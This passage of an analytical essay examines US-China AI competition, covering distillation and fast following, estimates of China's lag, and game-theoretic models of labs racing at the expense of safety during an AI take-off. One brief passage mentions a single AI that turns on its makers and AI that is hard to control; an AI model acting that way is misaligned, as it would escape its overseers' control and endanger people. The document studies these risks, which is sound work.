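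This is fast following, in which a follower progresses more cheaply because the leader went first. Its most controversial form is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Much of that computing goes into failed attempts at hard problems, and a company that trains on the successful answers can skip most of the search. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed the gains, others can freely distil from its model.

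Followers therefore tend to speed up when the leader does. Hindustan Times compares them to a water-skier, who can briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because distillation could close the gap but would hardly let ByteDance pull ahead.

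A leader can make copying harder, but this costs money. Anthropic has said that its new defences have so far cut the data that distillers harvest by 90–99%, and it may lose 5–7% of its revenue as a result. Keeping a model off the market altogether would protect it better but cost much more. Doing so would be worth more in a fast take-off. A company that reserves its best model for its own research for four months gains one doubling over anything outsiders can copy at today's pace, but would gain four if doublings were monthly.

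### How far China trails

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it calculated how long it had been since the top American score on its index was no higher than that day's top Chinese score, treating scores within one point of each other as equal.

This method can make the gap look too small, because companies release models in steps. Suppose the best American model scores 150 in August and the next one scores 158 the following April. A Chinese model that scores 151 in May has only just matched a nine-month-old American model. Epoch's method would give a gap of about one month, because the American record stood at 150 until April.

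Something like this may explain an oddity in the figures for 2026. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, have trailed closed models since January by an average of four months and 8 index points. But at 14 points a year, the frontier takes seven months to gain 8 points, not the four months of the measured lag.

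Another problem is that release dates can understate the American lead. Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. An analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, showed how much the measured gap between Chinese and American models depends on the test. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, noted that K3 seemed to match American models released only 7 to 49 days earlier on some benchmarks, but questioned that reading. In April, US government testers had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that this lead might have disappeared. A joint American and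 British assessment then put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to an expert interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*.

Epoch's scores also allow a rough check on whether followers keep pace when the frontier moves quickly. DeepSeek's R1 scored about 139 when it was released in January 2025, against 143 for OpenAI's o1. By December the best American model scored 154, a gain of 11 points, and the best Chinese model scored 145, a gain of 6. This is weak evidence that a follower can speed up and still lose ground, because the individual scores are uncertain by two points or more and January 2025 was an unusually good moment for China.

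### How far China would trail without help

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how much distillation narrows the gap between American and Chinese AI developers, and ChinaTalk sets out IFP's reasoning. The top American developers have access to about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, partly from DeepSeek's experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This leaves a gap of about 6.5 months, close to what Epoch measured.

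The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because other factors that help Chinese developers or hold back American ones could also explain why the gap isn't 13 months. The conversion from compute to time is uncertain too. Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's estimate implies that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* assumes that a tenfold advantage, or 3.3 doublings, is worth one to two years. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that a fivefold advantage will give a lead of three to six months, because both countries divide their chips among many companies and uses.

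The evidence on distillation is thin as well. In one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But DeepSeek had full access to the stronger model and was improving a model far below the frontier, advantages that a company copying a rival's best model lacks.

Experts disagree about how much Chinese developers gain from following American ones. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft thinks that the gap, which he and others put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk estimates a lag of 13 to 14 months without any fast following, since followers can also pick up research ideas and buy training data more cheaply a few months late. It also infers that Chinese developers would lose some of this help if American ones slowed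 down. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026), a specialist in AI policy, said that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much as distillation, and that Chinese engineers are innovative. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) goes further and argues that distillation helps get a reasoning model started but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

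The new defences against distillation should help show how much distillation matters. If IFP is right and the defences hold, the gap should widen towards 13 months as Chinese developers run out of fresh answers to train on, but it should hardly change if distillation matters little. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could reach nine months. However, the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any widening.

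### When a lead feeds itself

A lead can also last because its benefits help to extend it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use, the hardware to run it and, in some versions, capital. Copying tends to close these gaps, but wider use of AI widens them, because it produces experience that improves the AI and income that pays for more hardware. Sytsma calls a temporary lead a first-mover advantage. If the widening effects outweigh copying and the follower can no longer restore the balance in time, he calls the lead a "decisive economic advantage".

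Sytsma found that AI does not have to improve itself for this to happen. A simplified version of his model, with invented numbers, shows why. Let T be the gap in technology and D the gap in adoption. Left alone, the first would close at a rate of 30% a year through copying, and the second at 20%. But each gap also adds to the other, with strength k:

dT/dt = −0.3T + kD

dD/dt = kT − 0.2D

The gaps eventually close if k² is smaller than 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and grow without limit if it is larger. In the long run, they halve about every 16 years with k = 0.2 and double about every 13 years with k = 0.3, even though either gap alone would close.

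If every process in this example ran ten times as fast, 13 years would become 1.3, but the follower would still catch up. For the gap to grow instead, some processes have to speed up more than others. For example, a temporary lead can become permanent if AI research and investment accelerate while copying stays at its old pace.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions, since nobody knows the true values. Both convergence and dominance occurred across broad ranges of these assumptions. Followers got much better results by acting while the gap was small. They could often delay or prevent dominance that came from investment and adoption, but could do little about an intelligence explosion once it had begun. For the model, Sytsma assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and works reliably, but finds in an appendix that dominance remains possible if AI replaces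 people only imperfectly.

Some of the conditions for a self-reinforcing American lead already exist. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, so they have far less money to spend on chips. But American companies earn this money by selling access to their models, and Chinese developers use that access to collect answers to train their own models on.

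### Invention or adoption

A country can have an excellent model and too few chips to use it widely. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would match American ones that year but that America's larger stock of chips would matter more. Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch's index, but the chip shortage was real. When Moonshot launched its earlier Kimi K2 model in July 2025, it admitted within days that the service was extremely slow, as Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports.

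The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues more broadly in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or AI, raise productivity only as they spread through many industries over decades, so the country that adopts them most widely comes out ahead. Many historians of great-power competition think instead that countries rise by dominating the newest industries and collecting the profits while their monopoly lasts. In Ding's view, wide adoption depends most on a large supply of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, and much less on a few brilliant inventors.

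His account of the Second Industrial Revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, is a good test of the two theories because they predict different leading countries. Germany led in chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time. Its firms made well over three-quarters of the world's synthetic dyes, and Germans won five of the first 13 Nobel Prizes in chemistry, while Americans won none. If dominating new industries were decisive, Germany should have been the country to displace Britain as the leading economy.

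The United States did so instead, and Ding credits its machine tools and its system of interchangeable parts, which were made by machine and so alike that workers could assemble them without filing each one to fit. The system spread from government armouries to private makers of guns and sewing machines, and later to bicycles and cars. Britain had known about it since the 1850s, when it bought American machines for its rifle factory at Enfield. But the United States trained many more mechanical engineers, partly in the colleges that Congress began to fund with land grants in 1862. American engineers also agreed on standard sizes for screws and other parts, so one factory could use another's designs and tools.

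Figures from the economic historian Angus Maddison support part of this story. American output per person rose from 77% of Britain's in 1870 to 108% in 1913. Germany's rose from 58% to 74%, which narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. However, American and German growth rates were close, at about 1.8% and 1.6% a year. The United States also had a huge home market, abundant coal and ore, and scarce labour that made machines attractive. The case is fairly clear evidence that leading in the newest science was not enough to overtake Britain, but weaker evidence that engineering skills made the difference.

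The case also unfolded very slowly. American armouries had mastered interchangeable parts by the 1840s, about 60 years before the country passed Britain in output per person. Over such a period, a head start of a few months or years in invention hardly matters. The comparison fits AI well if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption will take decades, but poorly if there is a fast take-off. AI that could do the work of engineers would remove the shortage of skills on which Ding's theory depends, and the country with the best models and the most chips might then lead in adoption too.

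Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as a bet on adoption. China accepts that its models will be one to two years behind while it builds up its own chip industry, and tries to put AI into robots, drones and factories faster than the United States does. If capability doubles once a year, a lag of one to two years means American models are two to four times as capable as China's, and better factories might make up for that. If capability doubles every four months, the same lag makes them 8 to 64 times as capable.

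## Why rivals race, and what speed does to the incentive

A lead can be worth a great deal, but a developer that causes a catastrophe while pursuing one suffers from it too. Game theorists explain why developers might still accept a higher risk of disaster with models in which each rival keeps most of the gain from going faster while everyone shares the danger. Each rival then does what is best for itself, and all of them end up worse off than if they had agreed to go more slowly.

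The best-known model of this kind doesn't include time, so it can't show whether faster AI progress makes racing worse.

### Races without a clock

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

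A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01/μ, however many rivals it has. The added danger matters only if the team wins, and each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. So with more rivals, a team's own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, and the team has less reason to be careful. In equilibrium, when no team can gain by changing its choice alone, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is more than 1.

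These choices depend on what each team knows. A team that knows only its own capability cuts safety if it is weak and can keep more if it is strong. When all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can choose only as much safety as its lead allows. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, for example, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.2, which that team would prefer to certain defeat. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster when e = 1 and μ = 2.

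| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals and more knowledge usually raise the danger here. But when capability matters much more than cutting corners (μ above about 7) and teams know only their own capability, five teams are safer than two, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Knowing rivals' capabilities can also lower the risk. With e = 0.5, μ = 1 and two teams, the risk is 42% if both capabilities are public and 56% if each team knows only its own.

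Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that the case for secrecy is weaker still. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part. In their model of two states, the chance that the first one wins is

e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

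where k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, e is now the usual mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time if m = 1 and 99% of the time if m = 50. Armstrong and colleagues' rule is the extreme case in which m is infinite.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. When capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut safety drastically. The second effect outweighs the first only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise, it is safer for states to know how capable their rivals are than to know only their own capabilities.

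During the race for the atomic bomb, Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he urged the US government to delay while the scientists did more calculations. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government put speed first partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

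Neither model includes time. Each team chooses once, and the formulas are the same for a ten-year race as for a ten-week one. To apply the models to the rate of AI progress, one has to decide which of their quantities the rate would change. A fast take-off might leave the loser at the winner's mercy, which would raise enmity (e). In the two-team race with full knowledge from the table, the risk is 42% with e = 1 and 23% with e = 0.5. A fast take-off might also make a lead of a few months more decisive.

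But faster progress also widens the gap in capability between a leader and a follower a few months behind, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a wider lead can take more safety precautions. Whether a real leader can do the same depends on how safety uses up the lead. If safety means limits that make an AI system somewhat less capable, a wider gap leaves more room for them. If it means a three-month test, a leader three months ahead uses up its whole lead on the test at any rate of progress.

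### How far away the prize is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the distance to the finish varies. Two developers work through W steps, and the first to finish wins a prize B. At every step they also share a smaller income b from product sales. A safe developer pays a cost at each step and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one avoids the cost and moves at a higher speed s, but has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The paper then simulates a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better.

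If the prize is near, B/W is much larger than b, so income along the way hardly matters. Two safe rivals each average B/2W per step. Two unsafe rivals also split the prize but finish s times as fast, so they each average (1 − p)sB/2W. Both would therefore do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize unless it suffers a setback, so its average payoff is (1 − p)sB/W, where p is the chance of a setback. The safe player gets almost nothing. If opponents are equally likely to be safe or unsafe, playing safe is better only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

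With s = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk lies between them, players would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe conduct takes over the population. Above 78%, the danger alone makes players careful, even without rules. Below 33%, the players as a group do better by taking the risk, although the model counts only their payoffs, not harm to anyone else.

If the prize is far away, safe conduct mostly wins. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the prize is 10,000 and lies a million steps ahead, so it is worth 0.01 per step, compared with an income of 4 per step. Detection also matters when the prize is distant, because a developer caught cutting corners earns nothing at that step. With the payoffs they use, if rivals or inspectors catch unsafe conduct 10% of the time, players who are always safe do better than players who are always unsafe once the risk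 of a setback exceeds about 56%. If unsafe conduct is caught half the time, always-safe players do better at any level of risk. The researchers also found cases in which a distant prize makes players so careful that they all earn less than they would by taking moderate risks.

In many repeated games, players can resolve this kind of conflict by cooperating at first and then copying the other player's last move. This strategy helps when the prize is far away but not when it is near, because the unsafe player gets ahead in the first step and the imitator never catches up. More players make the problem worse, since a single reckless one can beat everyone who is careful.

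*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) tests a stronger remedy for races with a near prize: safe players can slow down an unsafe rival, but they also slow themselves. If the sanction is severe enough to bring both players to a halt, safe conduct wins across the whole range of risk between 33% and 78%. Sanctions can also hold back useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards that speed up safe players avoid this problem in several of the cases studied.

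In these models, the distance to the prize is a number of steps, which faster progress doesn't reduce. But products bring in money by the month, so if each step takes half as long, a developer earns half as much per step. The prize stays the same, so the race becomes more like one with a near prize. A developer that believes the prize is near has the same incentives, even if it is actually far away. Han and colleagues therefore suspect that talk of imminent AGI could strongly influence the race.

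### How people behave when they fall behind

The players in these simulations mechanically copy successful strategies. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 people, recruited online, played a similar game for money. They played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 units against a safe rival, compared with 1 for safe development.

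From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but could lose everything in a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their unsafe choices.

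The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 choices made after the first round was that participants responded to what their rivals had just done. Among players who were level in the race and had themselves just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice were also more likely to make unsafe choices later.

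The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safety, each step ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded first-round choices. Being ahead didn't make players more careful if they had just made an unsafe choice against a safe rival. The researchers found all these patterns after their main predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

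In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states compete less when they know that one is far behind the other. The paper also describes an earlier model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a wide gap lowers the danger between rivals who can live with each other's success and raises it between bitter enemies. The experiment can't settle how a follower behaves when it is far behind, because the races were short and the gaps between players were usually small. The pace was also the same for every pair, so the experiment shows how people respond to a rival's move but not whether faster progress would make them respond more strongly.

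### What another month costs a racing lab

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a race between three labs during an AI take-off. The take-off begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab gives a fixed share of its compute to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Compute doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so a lab that slows down reaches each later stage with more compute than it would otherwise have had. Cutting the share used to make AI more capable from 50% to 25% therefore lengthens the take-off only from 18 months to 22.

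A delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each new level of capability, and in the model a year of their work cuts the danger at every later level by almost two-thirds. But the labs also spend longer running models that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month's delay, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the take-off. If cumulative hazard is H, the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

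A catastrophe at any of the three labs wipes out the value of them all. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's total value. Each month that a lab arrives ahead of a rival raises its odds of winning against that rival by about 8%, so a lab that arrives a year before two rivals that arrive together wins 55% of the time.

Suppose all three labs are racing and one considers taking a month longer. At that pace, V is about 8.25%. The lab controls only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay reduces cumulative hazard by 2.75% and raises the lab's expected value by the same proportion. It loses 0.25% because the money comes a month later and 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. The gain and loss cancel out, so the lab keeps its pace. If all three labs delayed by a month together, each would gain 8.25% and lose only 0.25%, because their odds of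 winning would not change.

In general, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

V > Nr + κ(N − 1)π

and a common rule for the whole industry accepts it if

V > r

Here N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate, or how much less the labs value money that arrives a month later. π is the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ is how strongly a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The term Nr is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The other term comes from the contest for the prize. With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, a racing lab's threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

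Gan also calculates what happens when only one of these two distortions is present.

| | Threshold for another month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of take-off | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab bears all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
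| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that maximises the labs' combined profit. It leaves out what the public would lose by waiting over four years longer for better AI, and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs. A milder rule would still help. If the labs could delay by at most 12 months, the best common share would give a take-off of 30 months and a 47% chance of catastrophe.

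### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe an assumed scenario, with the three companies, the 18-month take-off and the 75% chance of catastrophe taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Nobody has measured how much a month's head start improves a lab's chance of winning, so Gan chose κ to make racing labs use exactly 50% of their compute for research. The contest explains most of the speed in the model partly because Gan set its strength to account for whatever the other forces couldn't.

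The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on which distortion one removes first. Removing the reward for arriving first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the level under the common rule. But if each lab first has to bear all the danger it adds, the probability falls to 33%, and removing the reward afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total improvement. The two distortions reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight, relative to the danger, to every gain from speed, including the reward for arriving first.

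With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the racing threshold is 1.7% a month, about seven times the threshold under the common rule. The contest then accounts for 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order. If the chance is below about 12%, labs in the model would spend more than half their compute on research even with no prize for arriving first, because the danger is too small to justify waiting. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates of the danger are 5–10%, although these don't assume a full-speed take-off. If such estimates are right, it is much less certain that competition is the main reason labs hurry.

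In Gan's model, each lab has to keep the same research share throughout, so it can't slow down in return for a rival's restraint, whereas firms can in a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh. Gan also leaves out income earned during the take-off, which Han and colleagues found can make safe conduct profitable.

### How a faster take-off changes the race

Gan reran the model with take-offs that would last from 9 to 36 months if labs spent half their compute on research. The danger at that speed stayed at 75%, and the effect of a month's head start on the odds did not change either.

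| Take-off at a 50% research share | Research share chosen by racing labs | Length when racing | Catastrophe when racing | Length under a common rule | Catastrophe under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 95% | 7 months | 77% | 63 months | 10% |
| 12 months | 95% | 9 months | 79% | 65 months | 8% |
| 18 months | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 6% |
| 24 months | 37% | 26 months | 70% | 74 months | 5% |
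| 36 months | 33% | 39 months | 66% | 84 months | 4% |

Labs race harder in a short take-off because they gain less by slowing down. In the two shortest cases, they give customers nothing and put everything except the 5% for safety into research. A short take-off packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month with dangerous models in use carries more risk. At a 50% research share, another month of safety research cuts the hazard by about 11% whether the take-off lasts 9 months or 18, but the extra exposure adds 6.4% in the shorter take-off and only 2.6% in the longer one.

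This differs from the more familiar argument that a head start is worth more when capability grows quickly. A month's lead then means a wider gap in capability, so customers might be much keener to buy from the leader, which would mean a higher κ. Gan's table keeps κ fixed, so it omits this effect.

With an 18-month take-off, doubling κ pushes labs to the 95% limit and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 81%. Halving it reduces research to 8% of compute and the probability to 49%. If the value of a head start rises with the pace, a fast take-off makes racing considerably worse than the table suggests, but nobody has shown that the value rises this way in practice. For example, a customer who only needs a model to answer routine emails won't switch suppliers to get a model with twice the time horizon.

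Requiring more safety work makes the race less dangerous, but labs respond by going faster, because the safety work has already removed some of the danger that a further month of delay would reduce. When Gan raised every lab's safety share from 5% to 10%, racing labs increased their research from 50% to 59% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 67.5%. At a 25% safety share, they put all their remaining compute into research, and the probability fell to 54%, compared with 4% for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan does not expect the White House Accord of September 2026 to slow the race, because it covers safety controls but not speed, so each lab still gains as much from going faster.

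### More rivals, more speed

Third, the incentive to race grows with the number of competitors. In Gan's baseline, two labs would spend 11% of their compute on research and have a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three would spend 50%. Four would spend 95%, the limit, with a take-off of under 15 months and an 81% chance of catastrophe. Each additional lab gives the others one more rival to take the prize from and leaves every lab responsible for a smaller share of the danger.

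Those figures assume the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many labs there are. If each new lab instead adds its own danger, labs may spend less on research as their number grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the model's industry as a whole spends more on speed and less on safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

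They also identify a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though each expects to lose by reaching AGI. An invented example shows how this can be rational. Suppose that AGI is worth 10 to the firm that wins, every firm loses 20 in a catastrophe, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. A firm with no rivals would expect to lose 2 by building AGI (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20), so it would not build it. But if two rivals are already building it, a firm that stays out expects to lose 8. Suppose that joining raises the risk of catastrophe to 45% but gives the firm a one-in-three chance of winning. Its expected loss falls to about 7.2, so it joins.

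The critical number of firms matters for policy because it determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. When there are few firms, it can also improve safety, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. Above the critical number, it makes a catastrophe more likely. Restricting chips could therefore be useful in a crowded race but harmful in one with only a few competitors.

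The two models differ on how rivals respond when one firm slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to more caution, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down too if the prize is large enough, and by speeding up if it isn't. With three labs, the threshold is a prize three times as large as the value each lab keeps whoever wins, which is also Gan's baseline. At that baseline, a larger cut by one lab does make its rivals slow down, but only partly. If one lab adopts the research share of the common rule, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

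### Who joins when progress is slow

Slow progress should reduce the reward for a small lead. A company three months behind has a product almost as good as the leader's and can keep its customers while it catches up. A government three months behind has less reason to fear that its rival will dominate it. Developers also earn more before anyone wins the race, so a reckless one has more to lose. If the number of competitors stays fixed, all this would weaken their incentive to race.

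But the number of competitors is unlikely to stay fixed. If AI becomes steadily more useful over ten years, investors will see profits long before the most powerful systems arrive and will fund new companies. Governments will see its military uses and start their own programmes. If take-off lasted only a few months, most of these newcomers would not have time to hire researchers or build a data centre, and the race would stay among those already in it.

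By a rough estimate from Gan's model, one new rival is enough to cancel the benefit of doubling the length of the take-off. With three labs, lengthening the take-off from 18 to 36 months reduces the probability of catastrophe if labs race from 75% to 66%. A fourth lab raises the threshold for another month of delay to 10.6%. In the 36-month take-off, that is enough to make labs spend at least half their compute on research again, which brings the probability back to 75% or more.

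The balance changes if slower progress also makes a month's head start less valuable. If κ falls by half, the threshold for three labs drops from 8.3% to 4.5% a month, and it would take seven labs to raise it to its old level. Since nobody knows how κ varies with the rate of progress, the model can't show which of the two effects is larger.

Slow progress can also leave fewer rivals. It gives a leader years to build data centres and buy up competitors, and a leader that can fund its growth with the revenue from its lead can drive others out. More companies don't always mean less safety. A slow take-off is more likely to include small accidents that frighten customers and regulators while there is still time to act, so a company that neglects safety may lose business before it wins any prize. But AI companies will also be bigger and more profitable by then, and shareholders may accept a 10%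 increase in costs for safety less readily at a company worth trillions than at a young one.

When rivals can copy a leader quickly, being first brings less reward. In Gan's model, labs that published every finding at once would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. In practice, followers take months to copy a leader, so some reward for being first remains. But copying also attracts more rivals, because it lets newcomers reach the frontier for much less than the leaders spent.

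The balance between these effects depends on why progress is slow. If chips and electricity have become too expensive, few newcomers can afford to join, and the smaller reward for a lead should make the race less intense. If the leading companies are struggling to find new ideas, followers have time to copy the old ones, and the field is likely to become more crowded.

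## Safety work when progress is fast or slow

If racing labs slowed down, safety researchers would have longer to work on each new generation of models. In a short 2014 essay for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord gave several reasons to expect a better outcome from a slow take-off.

In 2014 safety researchers could only guess what advanced AI would look like, so much of their work might turn out to be useless. A slow take-off would give them years to work with systems close to the dangerous ones, which could make their work several times more valuable. The public would also see the danger coming and might become as concerned about it as about climate change. The total amount of safety work might then grow to hundreds of times what people had done before. With more time, researchers could also do more of it in sequence, with each project building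 on the last.

A slow take-off would probably also leave several developers with comparable systems. The existing balance of power would then last longer, and a single AI that failed or turned on its makers would do less damage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord weren't sure that having many developers was good overall. One reason for doubt is that in Gan's model, each additional lab makes the others race harder.

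They concluded that anyone who can influence the speed of AI development should push for a slow take-off. But they thought people doing safety research today should prepare for a fast one, because it would leave little time for anyone else to help.

### Which take-off early research should prepare for

The advice to prepare for a fast take-off relies on diminishing returns. Suppose that people will do a total of 100 units of safety work if the take-off is fast and 10,000 if it is slow, and that every 1% increase in the total reduces the risk by the same amount. One extra unit today adds 1% to the total in the fast case and only 0.01% in the slow one. Under these assumptions, anyone who gives a fast take-off more than about a 1% chance should prepare for it.

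The result changes if the returns to safety work follow a different pattern. If nothing works until researchers have put in 5,000 units, raising the total from 100 to 101 makes no difference. Early work can also make later work more productive. In a slow take-off, a researcher who founds a new field might make all 10,000 later units 1% more productive. That would be worth 100 units, the same proportional gain as one extra unit brings in the fast case.

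The choice between safety work suited to fast progress and work suited to slow progress probably matters less now than it did in 2014. Researchers can now test their ideas on language models that millions of people use, and if the first dangerous systems are developed from these models, much of the same work will help at either speed.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested that their advice to push for a slow take-off might favour neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. People worried about safety had argued against such designs because they would be hard to understand and control, but an AI that is hard to understand may also find it harder to improve itself. The suggestion makes sense only if opacity slows capability research more than it slows safety research. Language models are a discouraging precedent, because companies already use them to speed up AI research even though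 researchers understand little of what happens inside them.

### When going slower lowers total risk

Whether a slower pace is safer depends on the kind of danger. State risk accumulates for as long as a given capability exists. Step risk comes from moving to a new capability and doesn't depend on how long the move takes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) takes this distinction from Bostrom and gives nuclear war as an example of state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of step risk.

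McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. Each further year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, might lower that chance by one percentage point. But a year's delay would also leave people without a safe superintelligence to prevent other disasters during that year. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural threats alone would add just 0.0001 percentage points of risk. On these figures, delay is worthwhile unless the other risks that AI could remove reach about 1% a year.

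Existing AI systems can also create state risk. Suppose criminals can misuse today's best model, and the next model would end this danger if it worked safely, perhaps by repairing the software they attack. Without preparation, releasing the next model carries a step risk of 8%. Every three months of safety work halves that risk. The table shows the cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of a catastrophe when the numbers are small.

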